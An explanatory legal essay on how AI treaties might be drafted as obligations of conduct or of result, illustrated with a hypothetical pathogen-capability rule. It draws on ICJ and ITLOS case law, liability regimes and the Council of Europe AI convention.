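# Obligations of conduct and obligations of result in AI treaties

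## What is the difference between owing a measure and owing an outcome?

A treaty may require a state to bring about or avoid a stated outcome, such as keeping its emissions below a set figure or its territory free of chemical weapons. International lawyers call this an obligation of result. A treaty may instead require a state to make a certain effort, with no promise that the effort will succeed. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct.

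The distinction comes from the French law of obligations. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* (Mayer, 2018) explains it with the example of a doctor. It would be unreasonable to hold her liable every time a patient fails to recover, but she must treat each patient to the best of her abilities and may face professional, civil or even criminal liability if she does not. A builder who contracts to deliver a house and fails to deliver it has broken the contract, no matter how hard the builder worked.

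States have begun to consider treaties on artificial intelligence, and anyone who drafts one has to choose between these forms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give an example of a danger that could move even rival powers to cooperate: AI may lower the barriers to developing weapons of mass destruction. A model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) has a dangerous capability if it can do something that could cause large-scale harm, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way. Suppose that governments want a treaty against one such capability, the ability to help someone make a pathogen. Their lawyers could write the central rule in at least three ways:

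- The ban: no Party shall build or permit such a model.
- The testing clause: each Party shall have every large model tested and shall report the results.
- The prevention clause: each Party shall take all appropriate measures to prevent such models.

These clauses are invented, but each resembles a real proposal. The ban takes the same form as Article I of an agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, that article bars states from developing AI capabilities that may lead to superintelligence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contains a proposal to require audits of any project above a certain size, which is closer to the testing clause. The prevention clause resembles the duty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that the law already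 requires states to regulate AI to protect the right to life. On that argument, states must keep assessing the risks and maintain laws and agencies to deal with them, but they have some freedom in choosing how.

### How a state's promise reaches a company

The "Party" in each clause is a state, but states build few of the models. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, observes that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, whereas private companies, most of them large, develop AI.

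A treaty binds only the states that have accepted it, so it has to reach those companies through national law. For example, a company that wants to mine the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction needs a state to sponsor it, and the Law of the Sea Convention gives that state a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on what that phrase means, the seabed disputes chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained that the treaty's rules take effect for companies because each state must use its power over the companies that have its nationality and are under its control. In practice, states do this with statutes, licences, inspections and penalties.

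Most duties in an AI treaty would therefore oblige governments to make somebody else do something. Under the testing clause, a government could run the tests itself or pass a law requiring companies to hire a tester. If a company refuses and its model goes untested, the government has broken its promise to the other parties.

The ban applies to companies through the word "permit", which is ambiguous. Suppose a company trains the forbidden model in secret. Its government can argue that it permitted nothing because it knew nothing. The other parties can reply that the model's existence on its territory is enough for a breach. On this strict reading, the clause bans an outcome, the existence of such a model, whoever built it and whatever the government knew. Drafters who want the strict reading should spell it out, since the seabed chamber held that even "ensure" required only best efforts.

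### What "tested" and "large" mean

A capability evaluation is a test meant to find out what an AI model can do. For the pathogen rule, a tester might ask the model questions about laboratory work and have specialists grade the answers, or compare how far novices get on a laboratory task with and without the model's help. Baker and colleagues give a similar rule as an example. Developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them to tests of how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developers would have to deal with it before deploying the model at scale.

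States may also want to test each other's models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists the main difficulties: the testers need to know they have the correct model, the procedure has to be secure for both sides, and the test has to work.

Testing every model would be impractical, so the clause covers only large ones, and the usual measure of size is training compute. Developers train a model by running large amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. A treaty might set the threshold at, say, 10^25 operations.

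A compute threshold measures what went into a model, but the drafters of a pathogen rule care about what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. The relation between compute and capability also changes over time because, as MIRI points out, better algorithms and hardware make it easier to train a dangerous model. A threshold that catches every worrying model when the treaty is signed may miss some a few years later.

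### Who breaks which rule

The three clauses address the same danger but have different consequences when something goes wrong. The table applies them to four situations, with the ban read strictly. Legal scholars have written little about how the distinction works for AI treaties, so the answers are inferences from the general definitions.

| Situation | The ban | The testing clause | The prevention clause |
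| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company builds a model that can help make a pathogen. The government had it tested, the tests missed the capability, and the government had done all it reasonably could. | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| The tests find the capability. The government reports this accurately and does nothing more. | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| A company builds such a model with too little compute to count as "large", and nobody tests it. | Breach | No breach | Depends on what the government could have known and done |
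| No company builds such a model, but the government lets large models go untested and makes no other effort. | No breach | Breach | Probably a breach |

Effort makes no difference under the ban. In the top row, the government has done everything right and is still in breach. The other parties face the same danger from the model as they would if the government had been careless, which helps justify a result that looks harsh. In the bottom row, the government has done nothing and complies only by luck.

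The testing clause requires a state to test and to report, and a state that does both has met its duty, whatever danger the test reveals. This makes the clause clear, but it also produces the awkward case in the second row, where a government finds the danger the treaty is about, reports it accurately, and has fully complied. Drafters can close this gap by attaching a consequence to the test result, as in the illustration from Baker and colleagues, where a bad result holds up deployment. The proposal in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would give an international network of AI Safety Institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced AI, the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

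Compliance with the prevention clause depends entirely on effort, which is judged by due diligence, meaning whether the state used the means reasonably available to it, given the risk. ITLOS noted that measures that count as diligent at one time may fall short later in light of new science or technology. This is useful for AI because a duty to take "all appropriate measures" would come to include better tests as researchers found them, while a treaty that names a particular test would have to be amended. The drawback is that governments acting in good faith can disagree about whether one of them has complied.

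The International Law Commission is a body of jurists that drafts statements of international law. Its *Summary record of the 2571st meeting* (1999) reports that one member, Economides, said states find obligations of conduct easier to accept, and that many wrongly think such obligations never make them legally responsible. A government that made no effort under the prevention clause would have broken the treaty.

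### Two pairs of labels that do not line up

In law, the ban and the testing clause are both obligations of result, and only the prevention clause is an obligation of conduct. The testing clause is an obligation of result because it requires the state to file a report, and a government that tries hard to file but fails has not met it. Outside the law, people usually sort rules like these into process and outcome, which groups the testing clause with the prevention clause as process and leaves the ban on its own.

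Climate treaties contain all three forms. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required certain developed states to keep their emissions within an assigned amount, which Mayer gives as his example of an obligation of result. The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets no such caps, but it requires each state to submit a national climate plan every five years and to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving the plan's goals. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, called the duty to submit plans both procedural and an obligation of result, and the duty to pursue measures an obligation of conduct. The court also held that filing a plan as a formality is not enough because its content matters too, so the types are less distinct than their labels suggest.

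The terms have caused trouble for specialists too. In 1976 the International Law Commission reversed the effect of the distinction. Its draft separated duties to adopt "a particular course of conduct" from duties to achieve a specified result, which would make the testing clause an obligation of conduct. Simma, another member at the 1999 meeting, said the reversal had gone unnoticed for many years. He also asked for views on the scholar P. M. Dupuy's proposal to rename the two types "obligation to endeavour" and "obligation to achieve". Dupuy's terms suit the pathogen example better than the standard ones, because a state has to achieve a completed test and a filed report, and has to endeavour to prevent the dangerous model.

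### Can measures stand in for the ban?

Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether another party is keeping an agreement. A government that limits its own AI while a rival secretly carries on may end up at a strategic disadvantage. Baker and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that states may refuse to limit themselves unless they can trust others to do the same, and that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others comply.

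Inspectors need to check that what a state has declared is accurate and that it has declared everything it had to. For the testing clause, they need to check whether the testers examined this model and got these scores, and whether there is another large model that the government never mentioned.

These demands lead to a simple argument about the three clauses, which we can call the substitution claim: nobody can verify a ban on building a dangerous capability, but inspectors can verify that a state took the measures it promised, so treaties should contain duties to take measures instead of bans on outcomes. Two of the questions Scher asks of any proposed treaty help explain the claim's appeal: does it prevent the thing people are worried about, and can other countries verify it? The ban would remove the danger if everyone obeyed it, but inspectors would have little to examine. Under the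 testing clause, they could examine models, records and scores, though it is uncertain how much of the danger the clause would remove.

Outcomes are not inherently hard to verify. The Kyoto Protocol's emission caps were outcomes, and it set up a system to monitor each state's progress towards them. If a ban on pathogen-capable models is harder to check, the reason must be what it prohibits. Officials can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns. A model's capability shows only when testers ask it the right questions in the right way, so they may miss a capability that it has.

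The step about measures is ambiguous, since the testing clause and the prevention clause are both duties to take measures. An inspector can demand a test report, but nobody can demand proof of "all appropriate measures" until the parties agree on what was appropriate. The claim is therefore most plausible for duties to take specified measures, which are obligations of result. A negotiator who put the claim into legal language as "replace obligations of result with obligations of conduct" would end up with the prevention clause, which doesn't list what inspectors should check.

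A duty that is easier to verify isn't necessarily the better one to put in a treaty. Baker and colleagues warn that even robust proof that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given mark on a risk test, leaves open whether the rule addresses the danger at all. There are also reasons other than verifiability to prefer one kind of duty to another. Mayer, for example, defends obligations of conduct in climate law because states cannot predict what it will cost to meet a fixed target over a decade or more.

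A treaty can contain both kinds of duty. The United Nations court observed that obligations of conduct and of result often coexist and pursue the same objectives by different means. The MIRI draft has both. Alongside the general bar in Article I, it sets thresholds for training runs, which would be monitored above one level and prohibited above another. Inspectors would check the training runs, and on a natural reading the general bar would still apply to a dangerous model built in another way.

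## When has a state breached each kind of duty?

The distinction entered French law as a point about proof. In 1925 the jurist René Demogue observed that a person suing over a broken contract has to prove different things depending on what the other side promised. If a carrier promised to deliver a crate to Lyon, the customer need only show that the crate never arrived, and the carrier has to pay unless it can show an outside cause, such as a flood. If a doctor promised careful treatment, the patient has to prove carelessness, because patients can die even when they are treated carefully.

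International lawyers adopted these terms and for a time changed their meaning. From the 1950s the International Law Commission worked on a general code of state responsibility, the rules on when a state has broken international law and what it then owes. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who led much of the work, sorted duties by whether a treaty tells the state which means to use, and by 1977 the Commission had adopted draft articles based on this distinction. If a treaty prescribed the means, Ago called the duty an obligation of conduct, and a state breached it as soon as it departed from those means, whatever the outcome. If a treaty named only a goal, he called the duty an obligation of result. The state could then choose its means and broke the treaty only if it missed the goal in the end, so a government whose first attempt had failed could sometimes still comply with a second.

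Under Ago's scheme, an obligation of conduct, such as the testing clause, is therefore strict, whereas in French law obligations of conduct are the lenient type. The doctor's duty also fits poorly into Ago's scheme, because it neither prescribes exact means nor requires a particular result. Ago covered duties of prevention in a separate article, under which a state was in breach only if the event it had to prevent occurred.

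Pierre-Marie Dupuy, whose proposal to rename the two types came up at the Commission's 1999 meeting, attacked the scheme that same year. He objected that Ago had kept the civil lawyers' terms but reversed their effect, so that the type they considered lighter became the heavier one. James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who by then led the work, recommended dropping the classification, and the Commission left it out of its final articles in 2001. Those articles define a breach as an act of a state that does not conform to what an obligation requires, whatever kind of obligation it is. In its commentary, the Commission accepts that the distinction may help determine when a breach has occurred, but nothing else in the articles depends on it. The articles cover what follows once a state has broken a rule, while the rule itself determines what the state must do. One part of Ago's scheme, on duties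 to prevent an event, survived, and it affects how an AI treaty would work.

### Reading the clause

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) still uses the two labels in the French sense. No court has yet ruled on a treaty duty concerning AI, so the conclusions about the pathogen example below are inferred from cases about a river, a genocide, the seabed and the climate.

The ICJ's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) contains the court's fullest account of how to distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. Some governments had argued that the climate treaties impose onerous duties to cut emissions, others that states had designed them not to be onerous, or in places not even binding. In paragraph 175 the court called the distinction useful and recalled that it had relied on it before, but said it is "not necessarily an impermeable one", because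 a single duty may have features of both types. Neither type is automatically more onerous than the other. Some provisions do not fit either label readily, and a court has to examine each on its own terms and in its circumstances.

An obligation of conduct can be more demanding than an obligation of result, contrary to the common view. A duty to do everything possible to keep pathogen-capable models from appearing is an obligation of conduct and might require a large agency with powers of inspection, while filing a one-page form each year is an obligation of result that costs a government almost nothing.

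Under the ICJ's test, a state breaches an obligation of result if it fails to achieve the result, and an obligation of conduct if it fails to use every means at its disposal.

The judges classed the Paris Agreement's duty to submit climate plans as one of result and its duty to pursue measures as one of conduct. Both duties appear in the same short paragraph of the treaty, and their wording explains most of the difference. Each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" its plans, so a state that submits none is in breach. Parties need only "pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving" what the plans set out, so the measures must be reasonably capable of achieving the plan but need not succeed. Control may explain the rest, though the judges did not say so. A government can submit a plan whatever happens to its economy, but its emissions depend on millions of firms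 and households. Similarly, Demogue's carrier has more control over delivering goods than his doctor has over curing a patient.

The content of a plan also counts towards compliance. The Paris Agreement expects each plan to reflect a party's "highest possible ambition", and the ICJ held that states must exercise stringent due diligence when they decide what goes into it. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, accordingly treats submitting plans as an obligation of result and preparing them with care as an obligation of conduct.

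Suppose a government files its report under the testing clause on time, but the report rests on ten trivial questions about laboratory work. A court that followed the climate opinion would look at the content and could find a breach. The climate judges, however, could read the national plans in light of the 1.5°C temperature goal, which the parties owe collectively, and they held that the plans taken together must be capable of reaching it. An AI treaty that listed tests but stated no objective would give a court much less to measure a report against. A stated outcome can therefore help a court decide whether a state has breached its duty, even if no single state promises to secure that outcome.

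The International Court of Justice has not classified duties to adopt national measures consistently. In its 2010 judgment on the River Uruguay, it classed a duty to make and enforce national rules as an obligation of conduct. In 2025 it treated a duty to "adopt national policies and take corresponding measures" as an obligation of result, which a state meets only with policies able to achieve the goal. A provision in an AI treaty that each party "shall adopt laws on advanced AI" could be classified as either. The practical difference may be small, since a law that exists only on paper would not satisfy either kind of obligation.

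The judges also recalled a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, in which the court had listed a third type, "obligations of performance", but they did not develop it. The term would suit the duty to run a test, which is legally an obligation of result even though people would ordinarily call testing an activity.

### Breach of a named measure

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, the ICJ (2010) ruled on duties of both types. Argentina and Uruguay share the river under a 1975 treaty. A state that plans large works on the river must first inform a joint commission, which has 30 days to give a preliminary view. The state must then notify the other country, which has 180 days to respond, and the two negotiate if they disagree. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills without giving the commission information it had repeatedly requested, and construction of one mill began before the negotiations had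 ended.

The court found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached these procedural duties. To do so, it had to establish what Uruguay had sent, to whom and when, but not whether the mills did any harm. The testing clause would call for the same kind of inquiry.

Argentina also claimed that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution, which Argentina regarded as an obligation of result. The judges held that it was an obligation of conduct, requiring due diligence. They examined the evidence for each pollutant, found no conclusive proof of a lack of diligence or of harm to the river, and ruled by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached the duty. Argentina bore the burden of proof, and in several instances it could not link a substance in the water to the mill. A state that accused another of lax supervision of an AI company would find this harder, since nearly all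 the evidence would be inside the company. Treaties can shift the burden of proof to ease this problem.

The ICJ also found nothing in the river treaty to suggest that a state could satisfy its substantive duties merely by following the procedures, or that breaching a procedural duty automatically breached a substantive one. States have to answer for each kind of duty separately. This matters for the substitution claim because, if a treaty contains both the testing clause and the prevention clause, a government that has filed every report still has to show diligence. If the treaty contains only the testing clause, filing the reports is enough, at least under that treaty.

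Argentina asked the court to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, but the judges refused. The treaty did not forbid Uruguay to build once the negotiation period had ended, and the mill had breached no substantive duty. The judges therefore found it sufficient to declare that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the division between procedure and substance artificial and complain that it ruled out compensation. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued in dissent that proper consultation might have led to a more suitable site for the mills.

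By the same reasoning, a state that let a company deploy a large model without the required tests might face only a declaration of breach, with the model still in use. Drafters can prevent this by adding a rule that the river treaty lacked. If a treaty forbids deployment until the test report is in and the other parties have reviewed it, keeping an untested model in use is itself a breach, and the other parties can demand that the use stop.

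### Breach of a duty of effort

For the prevention clause, the cases suggest that a court would ask roughly these questions:

1. Did the state know of a serious risk, or should it have known?
2. Did it have the power to influence the people who were creating the risk?
3. What measures could one reasonably expect from this state, given the risk and its resources?
4. Did it take those measures and enforce them?
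5. If the duty is to prevent an event, has the event happened?

Most of this comes from the case that Bosnia and Herzegovina brought over the July 1995 massacres at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys. The ICJ (2007) held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent genocide, but not for committing it or being complicit in it.

The court held that the duty to act begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, even if the state is not certain that the harm will occur. Serbia's leaders may not have known that a decision to kill had been made, but they knew of the hatred in the region, and a European Union negotiator had come to Belgrade to press his concerns. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute,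 cites the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, in which the ICJ held that the presence of something harmful on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of it. A government could make the same argument about a secret training run, but its argument would be weaker if it had never tried to find out, because under the climate opinion states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk. A state can also learn of a risk from another government. In a 2021 report on cyberattacks, a group of experts from UN member states treated a state as knowing if another had notified it in good faith, though the group did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks.

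A state's influence can reach across borders. Serbia had a duty to prevent the killing at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, because of its close political, military and financial ties with the forces that carried it out. The ICJ said that the capacity to influence varies greatly between states and depends partly on such links. States that supply chips or cloud computing to foreign AI developers may have similar influence. Luo (2026) proposes that states carry out their due diligence by regulating chip and cloud suppliers, which can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. The regulation would become stricter as the harm grows more severe or likely, and as the supplier has more knowledge and control. The state would still hold the international duty.

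In its 2011 opinion, the seabed chamber read "ensure" as a duty of best efforts. The state must use adequate means and do its utmost, and riskier activities require more of it. The chamber held that a contract with the company is not enough to meet this duty and that the state also needs laws, regulations and administrative measures. A government that relied only on the voluntary safety commitments of its AI companies would be open to the same objection.

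In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ said that due diligence requires a state not only to adopt rules but also to enforce them vigilantly and monitor private operators. It also held that a state has not been diligent if it authorises works liable to affect the river without first assessing their environmental impact. The river treaty did not mention such assessments, but the practice had become so widely accepted that general international law may now require it. If capability evaluations became equally standard, a state that let companies train very large models without them could breach the prevention clause in the same way. The court let each state decide what an assessment must contain, which is a weakness for AI, where the quality of the test matters so much.

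ITLOS said in its 2024 climate opinion that due diligence requires a state to have legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and to be vigilant enough to make the system work. The tribunal considered due diligence particularly relevant where private parties carry out most of the activity, as they do in AI development. It expected more from states with greater capabilities and resources. A commentary on a Columbia Law School blog notes that the tribunal also rejected the idea that due diligence depends largely on a state's discretion. The ICJ agreed in 2025 that courts should determine objectively what diligence requires.

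The ICJ's factors translate fairly easily to AI. The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do. A state must use readily available technologies to reduce the risk and take account of international standards even if they are not binding, and it cannot use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Evaluation methods that national AI institutes agree on could therefore raise the standard without a treaty amendment. It is less clear how high the standard would be. The judges called the climate standard stringent, and they relied on Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports that set out the risk in great detail. Governments agree far less about AI risk, so a court would have to weigh more of the evidence itself.

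Serbia argued that it had been powerless, but the ICJ held that a state cannot escape responsibility even by proving that all its reasonable efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. The same reasoning applies to a government that does nothing about an AI model capable of helping to create pathogens, arguing that a foreign company would have built one anyway.

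### Does the feared event have to happen?

In the genocide case, the ICJ held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. The duty to act begins when the state becomes aware of the risk, but if no genocide follows, nobody can hold the state responsible for having done nothing. The court took this from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which kept the part of Ago's scheme under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs.

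The rule would be awkward for AI, because a government could neglect every precaution for years and be in breach only once a disaster happened. In its climate opinion, by contrast, the ICJ said that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes harm, and that it acts wrongfully if it fails to use the means at its disposal.

The genocide judgment and the climate opinion can be reconciled by looking at what each duty requires. A state breaches a duty to prevent an event only once the event occurs, but it breaches a duty to adopt and enforce measures by failing to take them. The prevention clause requires states to "take all appropriate measures to prevent such models", which could be read as either kind of duty. A government that had done nothing but had no dangerous model on its territory would cite the genocide judgment, and its accuser would cite the climate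 opinion. The accuser probably has the stronger argument because the clause requires measures, but a drafter can remove the doubt by adding a sentence saying that failure to take the measures is itself a breach.

The timing of a breach also depends on which event the clause aims to prevent. If it aims to prevent the use of a model to make a pathogen, then even on the strict view of the genocide judgment there is no breach until someone has used it that way. If the clause aims to prevent the model from existing, the breach comes earlier, and other states can complain while there may still be time to act.

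### Do states already owe diligence over AI?

States may already have some of these duties without any new treaty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, makes the most ambitious case for this. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures to prevent threatened serious or irreversible harm. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law and argues that, read together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

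The climate opinion supports parts of this argument. The ICJ accepted that precaution is an integral part of due diligence and that environmental harm can impair the right to life. However, it treated precaution as a guide to applying other duties, and it said that the territorial reach of human rights treaties depends on each treaty's terms. These treaties mainly require a state to protect people within its jurisdiction, while an engineered pathogen would spread across borders. This gap may matter less than it seems, because a state that regulates its AI companies well enough to protect its own population from a pandemic also protects its neighbours.

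Another argument starts from the old rule that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. UNIDIR traces this idea to a 1928 arbitration. An article on Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, and that the duty extends to harm to private companies and individuals abroad.

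The duty of due diligence to prevent harm to other states arguably covers AI, but this is unsettled. The best-developed version of the rule concerns the environment. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm require "all appropriate measures", but they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. A laboratory accident clearly qualifies, while a model that gives dangerous advice to someone who then commits a crime is a harder case. Cyberspace is a closer precedent, but the rule is disputed there too. In 2015 the UN expert group adopted it as a voluntary norm. Estonia and France are among the governments that call it binding, but states still disagree about its status, how much they must do, and how much they must know. The Commission added due diligence in general to its programme only in 2025. In her first report, which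 appeared in April 2026, its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat technology executives' warnings as grounds for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The warnings may also have a legal effect. Under the genocide judgment, a duty arises once a state should have learned of a serious risk, and a government can hardly claim it was unaware when its leading companies publicly warn of catastrophe.

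If a customary duty of this kind exists, it binds every state, including those that stay out of an AI treaty. Foster notes that the United States remains bound by customary climate law after it withdraws from the Paris Agreement. A treaty would also affect how courts apply the custom. According to the ICJ, a state that complies with the climate treaties has probably substantially met its customary duties, while a state outside them must show that its policies do as much. An AI treaty made up of specified tests could therefore become the standard of diligence for every state. That would be welcome if the tests were good, but poor tests would let governments argue that passing them was all the care required of them.

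### When a careful state's company causes a catastrophe

Suppose a government does everything right, including licensing large training runs, employing able testers and enforcing its rules. The tests still miss a capability in one model, and a customer uses that model to make a pathogen that kills people in forty countries.

The ICJ explained that when private parties cause harm, a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them, not for their acts. A state that regulated them adequately has not breached the prevention clause and owes no reparation. In 2011, the seabed chamber similarly held that a state that has met its obligations is not liable for damage caused by a company it sponsors, even if the company cannot pay for all of it. The chamber suggested that the International Seabed Authority consider a trust fund to cover the remaining damage.

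Under the ban, the same careful state would be in breach as soon as the model existed, unless one of the general excuses under international law applied. The most relevant is force majeure, which covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply. A capability that the testers overlooked would probably not qualify, since the government could have refused to license the training run.

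The victims could still sue the company in national courts. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Even if lawmakers closed these gaps, a company might not have enough assets to cover the losses from a pandemic, which run to trillions of dollars.

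#### Liability without breach

In the Space Liability Convention of 1972, states accepted that they must pay for some damage even when they have done nothing wrong. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. For damage in space, liability depends on fault. A launching state includes any state from whose territory or facility someone launches the object, so a private company's rocket can make its host government liable. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million.

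A comparable rule for AI would make a state liable for harm caused by any model a company trained there. Courts would not have to decide which tests were appropriate or obtain the company's records to see whether anyone ran them. The state would also have a reason to find dangers that its official checklist left out. Combined with a duty to take measures, the rule would cover harm that occurs even when every measure has been taken.

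But satellites are an easier case, because their debris can be traced to an owner and causes damage without anyone else's involvement. If an AI model contributed to a pandemic, a person would usually have chosen to use it to kill, perhaps with a copy that somebody in a third country had modified. A treaty would have to say how much a model must contribute before the state pays, and states might then argue about causation instead of diligence.

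States would also have to agree to strict liability. The ICJ noted that strict liability for hazardous activities, where it exists, mostly falls on private operators under particular treaties and national laws, and that new forms may be developing. The operator of a nuclear plant, for example, pays without proof of fault, usually up to a fixed limit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines nuclear liability, compensation schemes for vaccine injuries and the handling of systemic financial risk as models for AI, and takes from them strict liability, pooled compensation and collective sharing of risk. It also notes the obstacle that the states whose contributions a fund would need most are competing to build the technology.

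#### What a court can repair

Breach does not guarantee compensation either. A claimant has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrongful act and the damage, and the ICJ refused to presume one even for climate change. In the genocide case, the court held that Serbia could not defend itself against a finding of breach by arguing that its efforts would have failed. But in deciding compensation, it asked whether genocide would have been averted had Serbia acted. The judges could not be sure, so Bosnia received a declaration but no money. A state that neglected its AI companies could likewise contest damages by pointing to a similar model abroad and arguing that the harm would have happened anyway.

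Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the wrong, which the ICJ concedes may be difficult or unfeasible for environmental harm. Compensation covers losses that can be quantified, and a court may exceptionally award a lump sum where their exact extent is uncertain. If neither remedy is available, the injured state can seek satisfaction, such as an apology or a formal declaration. These remedies would be of little use after a pandemic and of none after the extinction that concerns Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, since nobody would be left to claim or to pay. A court also cannot recall a model after people have copied it. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ gave irreversible damage and the limits of reparation as reasons for vigilance and prevention, quoting its earlier judgment on the Danube dams.

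The more useful remedies are those available before any harm occurs. A state must end a continuing breach and, where circumstances warrant, give assurances that it will not repeat it, whether or not the breach has caused damage. Where a treaty protects a common interest, any party can demand this, even one that has not been harmed. But the ICJ can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, so an AI treaty would need a clause accepting it. The procedure is also slow. Argentina went to court over the pulp mills in May 2006, and in July the judges declined to halt construction while the case was pending. One mill began operating in November 2007, and the judgment came in April 2010.

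## Which kinds of duty do AI agreements and treaty drafts contain?

Courts start from the wording of a clause, so the kind of duty a state owes under an AI agreement can depend on two or three words. "Shall provide a report" requires a specific measure, "shall take appropriate measures" requires due diligence, and "shall not develop" bans an outcome. Drafters seldom say which kind they mean, so readers usually have to infer it.

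### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's (2024) Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.

The treaty is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU but not China. A signatory must not undermine a treaty's purpose, but it owes the duties in the text only once it has ratified and the treaty has taken effect. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed one ratification, by the EU. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty takes effect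 at least three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council member states. Even if four states had ratified the next day, the duties in the text would not have bound anyone before February 2027.

Most of the articles oblige each state to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some goal. In the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, the drafters say they chose this phrase so that a state could comply either with new rules or with rules it already had. Administrative steps can count, and so can guidance without legal force. The main duties, with the words that decide their type, are these:

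| Subject | Deciding words | Kind of duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving effect to the treaty (Art. 1) | "adopt or maintain appropriate" measures | Due diligence |
| Private companies (Art. 3) | "shall address risks and impacts" | Due diligence |
| Declaring how the state will deal with companies (Art. 3) | "shall specify in a declaration" | Specified measure |
| Human rights (Art. 4) | "measures to ensure" | Disputed |
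| Democratic processes (Art. 5) | "measures that seek to protect" | Due diligence |
| Controlled environments for testing AI (Art. 13) | "is called upon to enable" | Hardly a duty |
| Procedural safeguards for people whose rights AI significantly affects (Art. 15) | "shall ensure" that they "are available" | Outcome |
| Telling people they are dealing with a machine (Art. 15) | "shall seek to ensure" | Due diligence |
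| Managing risks (Art. 16) | "measures for the identification, assessment, prevention and mitigation" | Due diligence |
| Bans on certain uses (Art. 16) | "shall assess the need" | Specified measure |
| Reporting (Art. 24) | "shall provide a report" | Specified measure |
| Oversight bodies (Art. 26) | "shall establish or designate" | Specified measure |

Most of the specified measures involve paperwork or setting up institutions, such as making declarations, assessments, reports and appointments. The treaty requires states only to make an effort to address the risks themselves. The one clear obligation of result in the table concerns legal safeguards, which a government can provide through its own courts and agencies.

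Article 16, on risk management, comes closest to the prevention and testing clauses in the pathogen example. A state's measures must take account of how severe and probable the harm is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. They must also "require, where appropriate, testing" before first use and after significant changes. The words "where appropriate" keep this from being a specified measure, because a government that let a system go untested can argue that testing was not appropriate, and the other parties then have to show that it was.

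States can also choose how to organise risk assessment. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lets a state set risk categories in law or leave the assessment to the organisations that develop and use the systems, and these organisations can choose to assess only certain predefined kinds of system. The drafters reasoned that each state is best placed to make such choices, given its own legal, political and economic circumstances. The International Court of Justice has held that courts should judge diligence objectively, so a judge might allow less latitude than the drafters expected. But a dispute may never reach a judge, because the convention sends the parties to a conference that helps with "friendly settlement".

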